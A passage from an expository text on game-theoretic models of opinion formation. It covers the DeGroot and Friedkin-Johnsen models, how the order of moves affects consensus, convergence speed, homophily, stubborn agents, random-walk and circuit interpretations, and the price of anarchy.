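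Proskurnikov and Tempo state the exact conditions for convergence in networks that are not strongly connected. Opinions converge from every starting point if and only if each closed group is aperiodic. They converge to a consensus if and only if there is only one closed group and it is aperiodic. If all agents put positive weight on their own opinions, a consensus requires only that some agent influences all the others, directly or indirectly. Agents outside the closed group have no influence on the final opinion, however many agents listen to them.

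### When one agent moves at a time

If the three agents instead take turns in the order 1, 2, 3, each responding to the latest opinions, agent 1 moves to 0.55 as before. Agent 2 then sees 0.55 and 1 and moves to 0.775, and agent 3 sees 0.55 and 0.775 and moves to 0.6625. With further turns, the opinions converge to 13.6/19, or about 0.716, compared with 0.433 under simultaneous play. The table gives the final opinion for each order and its weight on each starting opinion.

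| Order of moves | Weight on agent 1's start (0) | Weight on agent 2's start (0.4) | Weight on agent 3's start (1) | Final opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 6/18 | 7/18 | 5/18 | 0.433 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 9/19 | 10/19 | 0.716 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 14/17 | 3/17 | 0.506 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 7/17 | 0 | 10/17 | 0.588 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 12/19 | 0 | 7/19 | 0.368 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 5/19 | 14/19 | 0 | 0.295 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 12/17 | 5/17 | 0 | 0.118 |

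The first agent to move loses all its influence, because it replaces its starting opinion before anyone has responded to it. If agent 1 goes first, its 0 has no effect and the group agrees on a high value, while if agent 3 goes first, its 1 has no effect and the group agrees on a low value. The order of moves therefore determines the weight each starting opinion gets. Every consensus is an equilibrium, so the payoffs alone don't determine which one the group reaches.

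In the ring of four, the final opinion depends on who moves first. Ampeliotis and Berberidis prove that agents who are not neighbours can move together without making the potential worse, since neither one's move affects the other's payoff. If agents 1 and 3 move first, they go to 0.6, and agents 2 and 4 then join them there. If agents 2 and 4 move first, everyone ends at 0.3. Neither order leads to the 0.45 reached with self-weight. *On the Impact of Social Media Recommendations on Opinion Consensus* (2022) finds that in a related game, opinions always reach a stable state if one agent updates at a time, but the state they reach can depend on the order.

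In *The Asynchronous DeGroot Dynamics*, Elboim, Peres and Peretz (2022) replace the fixed schedule with a random clock for each agent, who averages its neighbours' opinions whenever its clock rings. In a finite, strongly connected network the agents reach a consensus with probability 1. Its value depends on the order in which the clocks ring, but on average it equals the consensus of simultaneous play. In the standing example the possible first moves are +0.55, +0.1 and −0.8 for agents 1, 2 and 3. Multiplied by the influences 6, 7 and 5, they sum to 3.3 + 0.7 − 4 = 0, so the expected change in the influence-weighted average is 0. The expected change is also 0 at every later move.

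The expected outcome is thus 13/30 again, but the standard deviation is about 0.26, which is large for opinions that start between 0 and 1. Luck matters less in big groups. For undirected networks with equal splits and starting opinions between −1 and 1, Elboim and colleagues show that the variance of the final opinion is at most the largest number of neighbours divided by the number of links. For a ring of 1,000 people, the standard deviation is therefore at most about 0.045.

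When a weighted potential exists, it can be used to track progress towards agreement move by move. Elboim and colleagues use an "energy" equal, up to a constant factor, to the potential with its sign reversed. When agent i moves, the energy falls by π_i times the square of the distance moved. Without the condition on π, the energy can rise.

Repeated best response can even cycle. Suppose agent 1 copies agent 2, agent 2 copies agent 3 and agent 3 copies agent 1, with starting opinions (1, 0, 0). If they move repeatedly in the order 3, 1, 2, the opinions run through (1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the sixth move returns them to (1, 0, 0). Each move cuts the mover's cost from 1 to 0. No function can rise with every move in a cycle, so the game on this network has no potential function of any kind. If agent 1 had moved first, all three would have agreed on 0 after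 that single move.

This is the agreement game's version of a cycle that Bayer and colleagues found among three producers who each benefit from the output of one other producer. They conclude that in networks with directed cycles, one cannot safely treat a Nash equilibrium as the result of players separately improving their positions. This seems too pessimistic for the agreement game. When agents update at random times, the cycle of copiers eventually breaks, and in the running example, which also lacks a potential, all six fixed orders lead to agreement. Without a potential, however, agreement is no longer guaranteed for every order.

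### How long agreement takes

An equilibrium is of little use as a prediction if it takes thousands of rounds to reach. Ghaderi and Srikant measure the speed of simultaneous averaging in networks with two-way links and equal splits. Each round multiplies the distance from consensus by at most ρ, the size of the second-largest eigenvalue of W. An eigenvalue is a number by which W multiplies a particular pattern of opinions. W multiplies consensus by 1, and ρ belongs to the pattern of disagreement that shrinks most slowly. The time needed to approach consensus grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ). In the three-agent example ρ is 1/2, so in the long run each round roughly halves the disagreement.

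Repeated best response reaches agreement much faster on a complete graph, where everyone listens to everyone else, than on a ring, where each agent listens to its two neighbours. With 100 agents and a self-weight of 0.1, which ensures that the ring converges, the complete graph reduces any disagreement to less than 1% of its initial size in two rounds. The ring takes about 2,600 rounds in the worst case, and a ring twice as long takes about four times as many. After one round on the complete graph, each opinion is close to the average of the whole group, whereas an agent on the ring has heard only from its neighbours, and opinions from the far side take dozens of rounds of averaging to reach it.

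The economist Glenn Ellison had found the opposite in a coordination game with two strategies, where players usually best-respond but occasionally make random mistakes. In the long run, nearly everyone adopts the "risk-dominant" strategy, which is the better choice for a player who thinks opponents are equally likely to play either one. As Ghaderi and Srikant note, this happens very quickly on a ring and extremely slowly in a complete graph.

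In the app game, suppose everyone is on A and a match on B is worth 1.5 times a match on A. On a ring, an agent with one neighbour on each app gets 0.5 from A and 0.75 from B, so it switches to B. Two adjacent people who pick B by mistake are therefore enough to convert the ring, because they keep each other on B and their neighbours join them one after another. In a complete graph of 100 people, B is the better choice only for someone who sees at least 40 of the other 99 using it, so about 40 people would have to make the same mistake at nearly the same time. Local links help a small cluster of B users survive long enough to spread. Opinions on a scale don't need this protection, because each person can move part of the way instead of holding out against a majority, and the only obstacle is distance across the network. The network's shape alone is therefore not enough to predict how fast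 people will coordinate.

How slowly a ring approaches agreement also depends on the starting opinions. The worst case is a ring where one side begins high and the other low. Elboim and colleagues show that if n agents update at random times, their starting opinions are independent random draws, and each has a limited number of neighbours, the expected time to get within a fixed distance of agreement grows only like a power of log n in undirected networks, including rings. Without random starting opinions, the time grows at most polynomially with n in undirected networks, but exponentially in some directed networks.

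Golub and Jackson ask what slows agreement in large societies, and compare link density, the number of links per person, with homophily, the tendency to link to people like oneself. They divide a population into groups, draw links at random with probabilities that depend on the groups, and count the rounds until opinions are very close to their limit, starting from the least favourable opinions. For large n, the answer is within a factor of two of

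log n / log(1/h),

where h measures homophily. When there are two groups of equal size, h is simply the share of people's links that stay within their own group minus the share that cross over. In a society of 1,000 people with three quarters of links inside the groups, h is 0.5 and the formula gives about 10 rounds. If 95% of links are inside, h is 0.9 and it gives about 66.

Density does not appear in the formula, so the time to agreement is practically unchanged if everyone has twice as many links, divided between the groups in the same proportions. Members of each group come to share an opinion almost immediately, and from then on each round multiplies the gap between the groups by h. Extra links do not speed up agreement because each person still gives the same total weight to the other group. By contrast, a rumour that passes at a single contact travels faster when there are more links,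 and homophily hardly affects its speed.

The result requires the number of links per person to grow faster than (log n)², and requires links to be random within and between groups. It does not conflict with the ring, because there everybody has two links and a person's neighbours are not a representative sample of any larger group.

Slow agreement matters if people have to decide before they agree. Golub and Jackson consider a vote on a question with a right answer. Suppose 70% of voters belong to a majority group in which 45% have seen correct evidence, and the other 30% belong to a minority group in which 80% have. Overall, 55.5% have correct evidence, so an immediate vote gives the right result. Suppose instead that people average opinions before voting, with 5% of the majority's links going to the minority. After one round, opinions in the majority group cluster around 0.4675 on a scale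 where 1 is the truth, so the whole group would vote the wrong way. This remains true until the fourth round, when the group's average passes 0.5 on the way to 0.555.

Golub and Jackson also suggest estimating homophily from opinion surveys. The gap after t rounds is h^t times the initial gap, so its logarithm falls linearly in t with slope log h. Their paper opens with polls on whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion. In October 2004, 47% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats believed it had, and in March 2006 the figures were 41% and 7%. The gap shrank from 38 points to 34, which fits averaging between two groups who seldom talk to each other, but two polls are not enough to distinguish this from people having stopped changing their minds.

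### Players who look ahead

So far each agent has responded to the opinions it sees, as if they would stay put. The agents on the even ring would do better to notice that their neighbours keep jumping. Niazi, Özgüler and Yıldız (2017), in *Consensus as a Nash Equilibrium of a Dynamic Game*, let players plan instead. Theirs is a differential game, in which players choose whole paths through time. Each player chooses how fast to change its opinion at every moment from 0 to a fixed end time T, and minimises the total over that period of

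½ Σ_j w_ij (x_i − x_j)² + ½ (speed of change)².

They also include a penalty for leaving one's initial opinion, which we can set to 0 for the moment. A Nash equilibrium is now a set of paths, each of which is best given the others. Each agent balances the penalty for changing opinion quickly against the penalty for disagreement, which applies at every moment.

For given starting opinions, this game has exactly one equilibrium, whereas the one-shot game had a continuum. The difference is due to the penalty on speed. Without it, the players could jump to any consensus at the start and stay there, and no one would gain by deviating.

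Players do not quite reach agreement, however. In a group of n players who all give each other the weight w, each player's distance from the group average at the end is its initial distance divided by cosh(√(nw) T). The hyperbolic cosine, cosh, grows roughly exponentially, so the remaining distance is tiny for long periods but never 0. Niazi and colleagues describe the outcome without stubbornness as a full consensus, which is true only in the limit as T increases. Players fall short because a change of opinion is penalized as much late in the period as early, but a late change leaves less time to benefit from the agreement it brings. All players therefore stop changing their opinions at T, however far apart they still are.

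When the three agents of the standing example play this game, each agent's acceleration in equilibrium equals its opinion minus its neighbours' weighted mean. These accelerations cancel out when averaged with the influences 6/18, 7/18 and 5/18, so the influence-weighted average opinion moves at a constant speed. That speed must be 0, because no opinion is changing at time T. The average therefore stays at 13/30, and when T is large all three opinions end close to it. With T = 1 they finish at about 0.18, 0.42 and 0.75, and with T = 5 they all finish between 0.430 and 0.437. So agents who plan ahead and dislike sudden changes approach the same consensus as short-sighted agents who all average at once, but more smoothly. The game also has no order of moves that could change this consensus.

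Niazi and colleagues also solve the case where everyone else listens to a leader who listens to nobody, so the leader's opinion never changes. A short-sighted follower with no self-weight would adopt the leader's opinion in a single step, whereas one who plans ahead approaches it gradually. If the follower's weight on the leader is 0.4 and T is 5, about 8% of the initial distance between their opinions remains at the end.

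To solve the game, each player has to know the starting opinions and weights of the whole group and commit to a path in advance, while a French-DeGroot agent needs only its neighbours' current opinions. This makes the game an implausible description of how people form opinions, but it does show that convergence to 13/30 does not depend on agents being short-sighted.

*From Individual Motives to Partial Consensus* (Niazi and Özgüler, 2017) extends the game to several issues that players may regard as related. A player can move away from somebody on one issue because that person's views seem inconsistent. In the paper's example, agent 1 has an opinion of 0.3 on two issues it considers related, and agent 2 has opinions of 0.5 on the first and −0.5 on the second. Agent 1 moves away from agent 2 on the first issue, where they were closer, and towards agent 2 on the second.

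In this game every player also has some attachment to its initial opinions, so agreement is typically only partial, however long play continues. In the single-issue group of n players with equal weights w, each player in the long run keeps a fraction k/(k + nw) of its initial distance from the average, where k is the strength of the attachment.

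## Adding attachment to a prejudice

Agents who care only about agreement end up agreeing in any well-connected network, and real groups often don't. The usual remedy is to give each agent a second concern, a fixed opinion u_i that it dislikes leaving. Modellers call this opinion the agent's prejudice, without implying that it is wrong or bigoted. In most applications it is just the opinion that the agent held before the discussion began. *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks* writes the payoff as

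−½(1 − γ_i) Σ_j w_ij (x_i − x_j)² − ½ γ_i (x_i − u_i)².

The agent's attachment γ_i, between 0 and 1, is the share of weight it gives to its prejudice. When γ_i = 0, the second term disappears, leaving the agreement game.

### The best response

Let m be the weighted mean of the neighbours' opinions. With self-weights of 0, the slope of the payoff at an opinion z is

(1 − γ_i)(m − z) + γ_i (u_i − z),

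which is 0 when z = (1 − γ_i) m + γ_i u_i. The slope falls steadily as z rises, so this is the only best response, and it gives the update

x_i(t+1) = (1 − γ_i) Σ_j w_ij x_j(t) + γ_i u_i.

This rule is the Friedkin-Johnsen model. With γ = 1/2 and a prejudice of 0, agent 1 in the running example moves to half of 0.55, which is 0.275. An agent with a self-weight of 1/2 made the same first move. In later rounds, only its latest opinion held that agent back, while the prejudiced agent is pulled towards 0 in every round.

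Positive self-weights cause the same problem as before. *Modelling the coevolution of opinion dynamics and decision making in social dilemmas* (2026) notes that a positive self-weight in a game amounts to playing against oneself, and that a minor adjustment to the payoff fixes the problem. Without an adjustment, the strict best response of an agent with γ_i = 1/2 and a self-weight of 1/2 puts 2/3 of its weight on its prejudice.

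### Where the model came from, and its notations

Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, derived the rule without payoffs. Sociologists had been fitting an equation in which a person's opinion depends on other people's opinions and on background characteristics, assuming that opinions had already settled. Friedkin and Johnsen wanted to describe how opinions settle. In the first period of their model, background conditions alone determine opinions. In every later period, a person's opinion is α times a weighted sum of the previous period's opinions plus β times the effect of the same background conditions. If β = 1 − α and the weights add up to 1, this is the rule above with γ_i = 1 − α for everybody. The prejudice in their model therefore represents circumstances that keep acting on a person, who need not be attached to an old opinion.

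Friedkin and Johnsen also wanted to resolve a dispute in sociology between theories of conformity and theories of conflict. They argued that the same mechanism of influence can produce either outcome, depending on how far apart people's initial opinions are and how unevenly influence is distributed.

*Asymptotic analysis of the Friedkin-Johnsen model* (Pironti, 2018) uses a version that Friedkin and Johnsen published in 1999, which gives each person a separate weight. The game interpretation came later, and each group of researchers has kept its own symbols, some of which conflict. Friedkin and Johnsen use α for the weight on other people, while *Countering Election Sway* (Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis, 2025) uses it for the weight on the prejudice. Proskurnikov and Tempo use λ for openness to others, while *Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Diminishing Competition* (Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues,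 2024) uses it for the opposite. The table converts them all to γ.

| Work | Quantity used there | Attachment γ_i |
|---|---|---|
| Friedkin and Johnsen (1990) | α, one weight on others' opinions for the whole group | 1 − α |
| Proskurnikov and Tempo | susceptibility λ_i | 1 − λ_i |
| Pironti | immunity to influence σ_i | σ_i |
| Ristache and colleagues | resistance α_i | α_i |
| Ballotta and colleagues | competition λ_t, which changes over time | λ_t |
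| Bindel and colleagues | weight 1 on the internal opinion, total weight S_i on neighbours | 1/(1 + S_i) |
| Ghaderi and Srikant | stubbornness K_i, weight 1 on each of d_i neighbours | K_i/(d_i + K_i) |

The last two rows differ from the others in more than notation. Bindel and colleagues, like Ghaderi and Srikant, add up the penalties from all neighbours, so each extra neighbour adds to the social pressure on an agent and lowers its attachment to its prejudice. With K_i = 1, an agent with one neighbour has an attachment of 1/2, and an agent with nine has an attachment of 0.1. In the other notations, γ_i is a fixed trait, and an extra neighbour only takes a share of the attention the agent already gives to others. A modeller studying what happens when people gain contacts has to decide which assumption is more realistic.

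### The equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium therefore satisfies x = (I − Γ)W x + Γu, where I is the identity matrix and Γ is the diagonal matrix with the attachments on its diagonal. Collecting the terms in x gives

x = (I − (I − Γ)W)^(-1) Γu.

For the standing example, take γ = 1/2 for all three agents and let the prejudices be the starting opinions, u = (0, 0.4, 1). The conditions are

x_1 = 3/8 x_2 + 1/8 x_3,
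x_2 = 1/4 x_1 + 1/4 x_3 + 0.2,
x_3 = 1/4 x_1 + 1/4 x_2 + 0.5,

and the solution is (0.244, 0.428, 0.668). The matrix that multiplies u in the formula shows how much each prejudice contributes to each opinion.

| | Weight on u_1 (0) | Weight on u_2 (0.4) | Weight on u_3 (1) | Equilibrium opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.244 |
| Agent 2 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.428 |
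| Agent 3 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.668 |

Every row adds up to 1, so each agent's opinion is a weighted average of the three prejudices. Discussion shrinks the gap between the highest and lowest opinions from 1 to 0.424, where it remains. An agent's own prejudice has a weight greater than its attachment of 1/2, because some of its influence on the others comes back to it. For agent 1, this adds 0.1.

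The bottom row also illustrates Friedkin and Johnsen's point about conformity and conflict. If agents 1 and 2 share a prejudice m, agent 3 ends at 0.58 u_3 + 0.42 m, part of the way from its own view to the group's. That is the usual finding of conformity experiments, in which one person faces a united group. If agents 1 and 2 disagree, there is no group view to move towards, and agent 3's opinion depends on which of them influences it more.

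### When the equilibrium is unique and play reaches it

The matrix in the formula is invertible, and the equilibrium is unique, when every agent has a positive attachment or can reach an agent that does. One agent can reach another if a chain of agents connects them, with each agent listening to the next.

To see why, suppose there were two equilibria, and let D be the largest difference between any agent's opinions in the two. Consider an agent whose opinions differ by D. If its attachment γ_i is positive, the difference between its opinions is 1 − γ_i times the difference between its neighbours' two means. That is at most (1 − γ_i)D, which is less than D unless D is 0. If the agent has no attachment, its opinion is its neighbours' mean, so each neighbour's opinions must also differ by D, and so must those of each of their neighbours. Repeating this step eventually reaches an attached agent,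 so D is 0.

A similar calculation shows that simultaneous play converges. Write x* for the equilibrium. Subtracting the equilibrium condition from the update gives

x_i(t+1) − x_i* = (1 − γ_i) Σ_j w_ij (x_j(t) − x_j*).

If every agent's attachment is at least g, each round multiplies the largest distance from equilibrium by at most 1 − g. In the standing example, this distance at least halves each round, and after three rounds the opinions are 0.242, 0.431 and 0.666. If only some agents are attached, the shrinking starts with them and takes a few rounds to reach the rest.

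Agents approach the same equilibrium whether they take turns, move together or act at random, as long as none of them stops moving for good. In the agreement game, the outcome depended on the order of play, and three agents who copied one another in a circle could cycle forever. If those three agents have prejudices equal to their starting opinions, (1, 0, 0), and an attachment of only 0.1, they settle at about (0.369, 0.299, 0.332) in every order of play. Prejudices also end the oscillation on an even ring.

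One attached agent is enough if the network is strongly connected, as a lemma in *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) shows. Suppose that agent 3 in the standing example has an attachment of 0.01 and the others have none. At the only equilibrium, all three agents hold the opinion 1, which is agent 3's prejudice. They would also converge to 1 if agent 3 were a zealot, but much faster. With an attachment of 0.01, the remaining distance takes about 250 rounds to halve.

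Agents who cannot reach an attached agent follow French-DeGroot averaging among themselves, so they again have a continuum of equilibria. Proskurnikov and Tempo show that the model then converges from every starting point if and only if the averaging within this group does. All other agents end at a mixture of the prejudices and the group's final opinions. Tian and Wang (2016) study groups that discuss one issue after another, and also give a necessary and sufficient condition on the network for convergence.

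The speed of convergence depends on both the attachment and the network. Ghaderi and Srikant compare 11 agents on a ring with 11 on a complete graph when only one of them is stubborn. If that agent has K = 1, their model implies that the distance from equilibrium takes about 45 rounds to fall to 37% of its initial size on the ring, and about 120 on the complete graph. The ring is faster here, the reverse of the result without prejudices. The stubborn agent has only two neighbours pulling it away from its prejudice on the ring, which makes its attachment 1/3, compared with ten neighbours and an attachment of 1/11 on the complete graph. If the agent never moves, the complete graph is faster again, taking about 10 rounds compared with 25 on the ring.

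### What a very small prejudice does

The payoffs in the agreement game do not determine which consensus the agents reach. Adding even tiny attachments gives a single equilibrium, which approaches a particular consensus as the attachments shrink towards 0. For a strongly connected network, we can find this consensus with a short calculation.

Write m_i for the mean of agent i's neighbours. The equilibrium condition is then x_i − m_i = γ_i (u_i − m_i). Average both sides with the influences π_i from French-DeGroot averaging, which are 6/18, 7/18 and 5/18 in the standing example. Because the π-weighted average of the m_i equals that of the x_i, the left side vanishes, and

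Σ_i π_i γ_i (u_i − m_i) = 0.

When the attachments are tiny, x_i is almost equal to m_i for everyone, which in a connected network means that the opinions almost agree. Call the common value c. Every m_i is then close to c, and the equation gives

c = Σ_i π_i γ_i u_i / Σ_i π_i γ_i.

If all the attachments are equal, they cancel, and c is the influence-weighted average of the prejudices. In the running example this is 13/30, or about 0.433, the same consensus that simultaneous averaging reaches. Friedkin and Johnsen proved the equal case in an appendix and used it to present the models of French, Harary and DeGroot as limits of their own. Equal attachments of any size also keep the influence-weighted average of the equilibrium opinions at exactly 13/30, even when the agents are far from agreement, as at (0.244, 0.428, 0.668).

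Pironti proved the general case, in which each agent's influence is multiplied by its attachment. Suppose agents 1 and 2 have attachment 0.01 and agent 3 has 0.02. The weights 6, 7 and 5 become 6, 7 and 10, and c = 12.8/23, or about 0.557. The actual equilibrium is (0.553, 0.556, 0.563). The extra 0.01 of attachment pulls the group a good distance towards agent 3's view.

Over any fixed number of rounds, agents with tiny attachments behave almost exactly like French-DeGroot agents. They first come close to agreement near 0.433, then drift together towards 0.557, covering half of the remaining distance about every 54 rounds, so stopping after twenty rounds would give the wrong consensus. Pironti describes these two time scales and gives an example with four agents, who gather near 0.22 and then drift to 0.30. When the largest attachment is 0.01, the opinions need 361 rounds to settle, and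 when it is 0.001 they need 3,572.

Weak attachment to prejudices therefore selects a single equilibrium, but this is of limited use for prediction. The selected consensus depends on the ratios between attachments, and varying these ratios can produce any value between the lowest and the highest prejudice. To predict the consensus, an observer would have to measure ratios between quantities too small to notice. The case for 0.433 assumes that everyone is equally attached, and nobody has given a reason for this beyond simplicity.

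Ballotta and colleagues let the attachment fade over time instead. If all agents have the same attachment in each round and it tends to 0, they reach the French-DeGroot consensus, however slowly it fades. This fits the calculation above, since equal attachments never move the influence-weighted average. But when the attachment in round t is 1/(t + 1), the distance from consensus falls only roughly in proportion to 1/t, whereas plain averaging reduces it by a roughly constant factor each round. If attachments can fade at different rates, then for any weights, and any starting opinions that do not already agree, some fading pattern keeps the agents from reaching the French-DeGroot consensus.

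### Agents who never move

An agent with γ_i = 1 ignores its neighbours and stays at its prejudice. Ghaderi and Srikant call such agents fully stubborn and those with an attachment between 0 and 1 partially stubborn. In their notation, a fully stubborn agent has infinite K_i. Zealots behave in the same way, but the payoffs in the agreement game did not explain why. With a prejudice, a fully stubborn agent's payoff is −½(x_i − u_i)², so staying at u_i is its only best response.

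Ristache and colleagues study how someone could swing an election by making people stubborn. The manipulator in their model cannot change anyone's prejudice but can raise a person's attachment to 1, making that person a "stooge", named after the actors in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments. The manipulator tries to move the median opinion because it decides a vote. In the standing example with γ = 1/2, the median is agent 2's 0.428, and making agent 3 a stooge raises it to 0.531. Ristache and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm for choosing stooges can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best possible median.

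The model can also be rewritten using fully stubborn agents. For each agent i, add a dummy agent whose opinion is fixed at i's prejudice u_i. Agent i gives the dummy the weight γ_i and divides the remaining 1 − γ_i among its real neighbours as before. The Friedkin-Johnsen model with n agents then becomes a French-DeGroot model with 2n agents, as Proskurnikov and Tempo point out.

Bindel and colleagues also do the reverse, merging several fixed neighbours into a single prejudice. Suppose that agent 2 has no prejudice but follows two newspapers, whose fixed opinions are 0 and 1. It gives them weights of 0.3 and 0.2 respectively, and gives agents 1 and 3 a weight of 0.25 each. Its best response is the same as if it had an attachment of 0.5 and a prejudice of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, as in the standing example. Its cost (again without the ½) is 0.12 higher than with the single prejudice, whatever opinion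 it chooses, because the newspapers disagree and no opinion can match both.

### A random walk and an electrical circuit

Ghaderi and Srikant show that the equilibrium opinion of agent i is the expected value of the prejudice read by a random walker that starts at i. At each agent j it visits, the walker stops with probability γ_j and reads the prejudice u_j. Otherwise it moves to one of the agents that j listens to, choosing agent k with probability w_jk. Considering the first step shows why this holds. The expected value from i is γ_i u_i plus (1 − γ_i) times the weighted average of the expected values from i's neighbours, which is the equilibrium condition.

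The weights in the equilibrium table are thus stopping probabilities. A walker who starts at agent 1 stops there 60% of the time, at agent 2 26% of the time and at agent 3 14% of the time. The equilibrium is unique exactly when the walker is certain to stop eventually. This also helps explain the result about small prejudices. If the attachments are tiny, the walker moves around for so long that its starting point no longer matters. It spends a share π_j of its time at agent j and stops with probability γ_j on each visit, so its probability of stopping at j is proportional to π_j γ_j.

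PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, is closely related to this model. It is based on a surfer who follows random links but, with probability 0.15 at each step, jumps to a random page instead. Proskurnikov and Tempo explain that a page's rank is the average contribution of its prejudice to all final opinions when links are treated as weights and every attachment is 0.15. Friedkin had proposed this average as a measure of a person's influence in a group that does not reach agreement. At γ = 1/2, the three agents score 0.333, 0.367 and 0.300. Smaller attachments bring the scores closer to the French-DeGroot influences 0.333, 0.389 and 0.278, and larger ones make them more equal.

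If influence is mutual, one can build the equilibrium out of wire. In Ghaderi and Srikant's version, where each neighbour has a weight of 1, the condition for agent i is

Σ_j (x_j − x_i) + K_i (u_i − x_i) = 0,

with the sum running over i's neighbours. Read x_i as a voltage, and this is Kirchhoff's law that the currents flowing into a junction add up to 0. Each link is a resistor, and each prejudice is a battery with voltage u_i connected to the junction through a conductance of K_i.

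Five people in a line form a simple circuit. The two at the ends have prejudices of 0 and 1, and the three in between have none. If the ends are fully stubborn, the opinions are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, because the voltage drops equally across four equal resistors. If the ends have K = 1, each connects to its battery through one more equal resistor, so the same voltage is spread over six resistors and the opinions run from 1/6 to 5/6 in equal steps. The three in the middle get their opinions entirely from others, though they look like moderates with settled views of their own.

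A resistor conducts equally well in both directions, so the running example has no circuit of this kind, for the same reason that it has no potential function. The random-walk interpretation applies to any network.

### Is prejudice a motive or a device?

The prejudice term could be a patch rather than a claim about what people want, since modellers add it because the model without it wrongly predicts consensus. In the 1960s the psychologist Robert Abelson complained that a very broad class of models always ended in universal agreement, and he asked what one had to assume to get anything else. Bindel and colleagues introduce prejudices with the same complaint, quoting the sociologist David Krackhardt's remark that "in the real world consensus is usually not reached".

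This worry has some mathematical support. If the modeller can choose the prejudices freely, any pattern of opinions can be an equilibrium, because the modeller can pick positive attachments and solve the equilibrium condition for u. For instance, in the standing network, the opinions (0.3, 0.4, 0.6) are the equilibrium both with γ = 1/2 and prejudices of (0.15, 0.35, 0.85) and with γ = 0.8 and prejudices of about (0.26, 0.39, 0.66). Observing that a group has settled into disagreement is therefore no evidence for the model.

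But prejudices need not be free parameters. Friedkin and Johnsen took them to be the opinions people hold before they talk, which researchers can ask about in advance. Proskurnikov and Tempo note that researchers in this tradition often go further and set γ_i equal to the self-weight w_ii, on the view that confidence in one's own opinion and attachment to one's first opinion are the same trait. Proskurnikov and Tempo drop this assumption, since a prejudice might come from the media and have nothing to do with the first opinion. Once the prejudices u are known, the model rules out some outcomes. Each agent must end between its prejudice and its neighbours' mean, so agent 1, with a prejudice of 0 and neighbours who average 0.488, could not finish at 0.6. A group whose members all begin with the same opinion could not drift away from it. Friedkin and his colleagues have tested such predictions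 in the laboratory.

This makes the rule testable, but it does not show that the attachment is a motive. Removing an agent's neighbours would be a sharper test. A French-DeGroot agent who leaves the group keeps the last opinion it held there, whereas an agent with the payoff above returns to its prejudice, because only the penalty for departing from it remains. If people reliably returned to their old opinions some weeks after a discussion, it would be hard to dismiss the second penalty as a mere mathematical fix.

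Even then, one could not say whether the pull came from inside the person. The example with the two newspapers shows that loyalty to an old view and daily exposure to an unchanging source produce the same behaviour, and someone who leaves a discussion group usually goes back to the same newspapers. *Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2015) treats the two as one, describing stubborn agents as people who never forget their prejudices and so remain under the influence of outside conditions. The original 1990 model does not need to separate them, because its background conditions cover both. *Opinion evolution in time-varying social influence networks with prejudiced agents* (2017) refers to an "anchorage" to prejudices, a term that also leaves open whether the cause is internal or external.

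There is also some doubt about what x_i measures. *Opinion Dynamics* treats u_i as a private opinion and x_i as the opinion expressed in public. On this view nobody is ever persuaded. People say something between what they think and what their friends say, and the second penalty is the discomfort of misstating one's view. Bindel and colleagues instead treat u_i as an intrinsic belief and x_i as an overall opinion reached by compromise, and they relate the intrinsic belief to research that traces political orientations to education, background and perhaps genes. The equations are the same under both interpretations, but if the three agents in the standing example are only being polite, their private opinions after the discussion are still 0, 0.4 and 1.

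Engineers can add a prejudice term to robots without claiming that it describes a motive. Ballotta and colleagues use it to stop a malicious robot from quickly pulling the others away from their initial readings. They let the term fade so that the robots eventually agree, but concede that this may be unrealistic for people, who do not reasonably forget their initial opinions. For people, the case for treating the term as a motive depends mostly on whether the pull toward the initial opinion lasts after the conversation ends, and we cannot tell that from the equilibrium formula.

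## What equilibrium costs compared with the best outcome

Agents with prejudices settle into lasting disagreement. At this equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its opinion alone, but several agents changing theirs together might lower the group's total cost, called the social cost. Bindel and colleagues measure the group's loss by the price of anarchy, which is the social cost at equilibrium divided by the lowest social cost that any set of opinions could produce. A ratio of 1 means that the equilibrium already has the lowest possible social cost.

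Recall that agent i's cost in their game is

(x_i − u_i)² + Σ_j w_ij (x_i − x_j)²,

where the weights on the neighbours need not add up to 1.

### Three people in a line

Suppose three agents are connected in a line, with prejudices 0, 1/2 and 1 and a weight of 1 on each link. In equilibrium, the middle agent, agent 2, stays at its prejudice of 1/2 because its neighbours' opinions are equally far above and below that value. Agent 1 settles at 1/4, halfway between its prejudice and agent 2's opinion, and agent 3 settles at 3/4.

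| | Equilibrium opinion | Cost | Opinion at the optimum | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 5/36 |
| Agent 2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/18 |
| Agent 3 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 2/3 | 5/36 |
| Total | | 3/8 | | 1/3 |

The price of anarchy is 3/8 divided by 1/3, which is 9/8. To see where the loss comes from, suppose agent 1 moves a further distance d towards agent 2. Its own cost rises by 2d², while agent 2's cost falls by d/2 − d². The combined saving, d/2 − 3d², is largest at d = 1/12, which puts agent 1 at 1/3. Agent 1 has no reason to move there, because its own cost would rise by 1/72 and only agent 2 would benefit, by 5/144. Economists call this an externality, an effect on other people that the person causing it ignores.

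At the optimum, agents 1 and 3 each have slightly higher costs than at equilibrium, and only agent 2 has a lower cost. Adding up costs assumes that a unit of discomfort matters equally whoever feels it.

In the standing example with an attachment of 1/2, each agent gives its prejudice as much weight as all its neighbours together, so the same formula applies with the original weights. The social cost is 0.405 at the equilibrium (0.244, 0.428, 0.668). The minimum is 0.365, at about (0.339, 0.443, 0.617), so the price of anarchy is 1.11. Here too, agents 1 and 3 compromise more at the optimum than they would choose to.

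### The worst case on undirected networks

Bindel and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy is at most 9/8 on an undirected network, where the weights are symmetric. The example of three people in a line therefore has the worst possible ratio for such networks, whatever the number of people or their prejudices.

A weaker bound of 2 takes only a few lines. The equilibrium minimises the potential function

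Σ_i (x_i − u_i)² + Σ w_ij (x_i − x_j)²,

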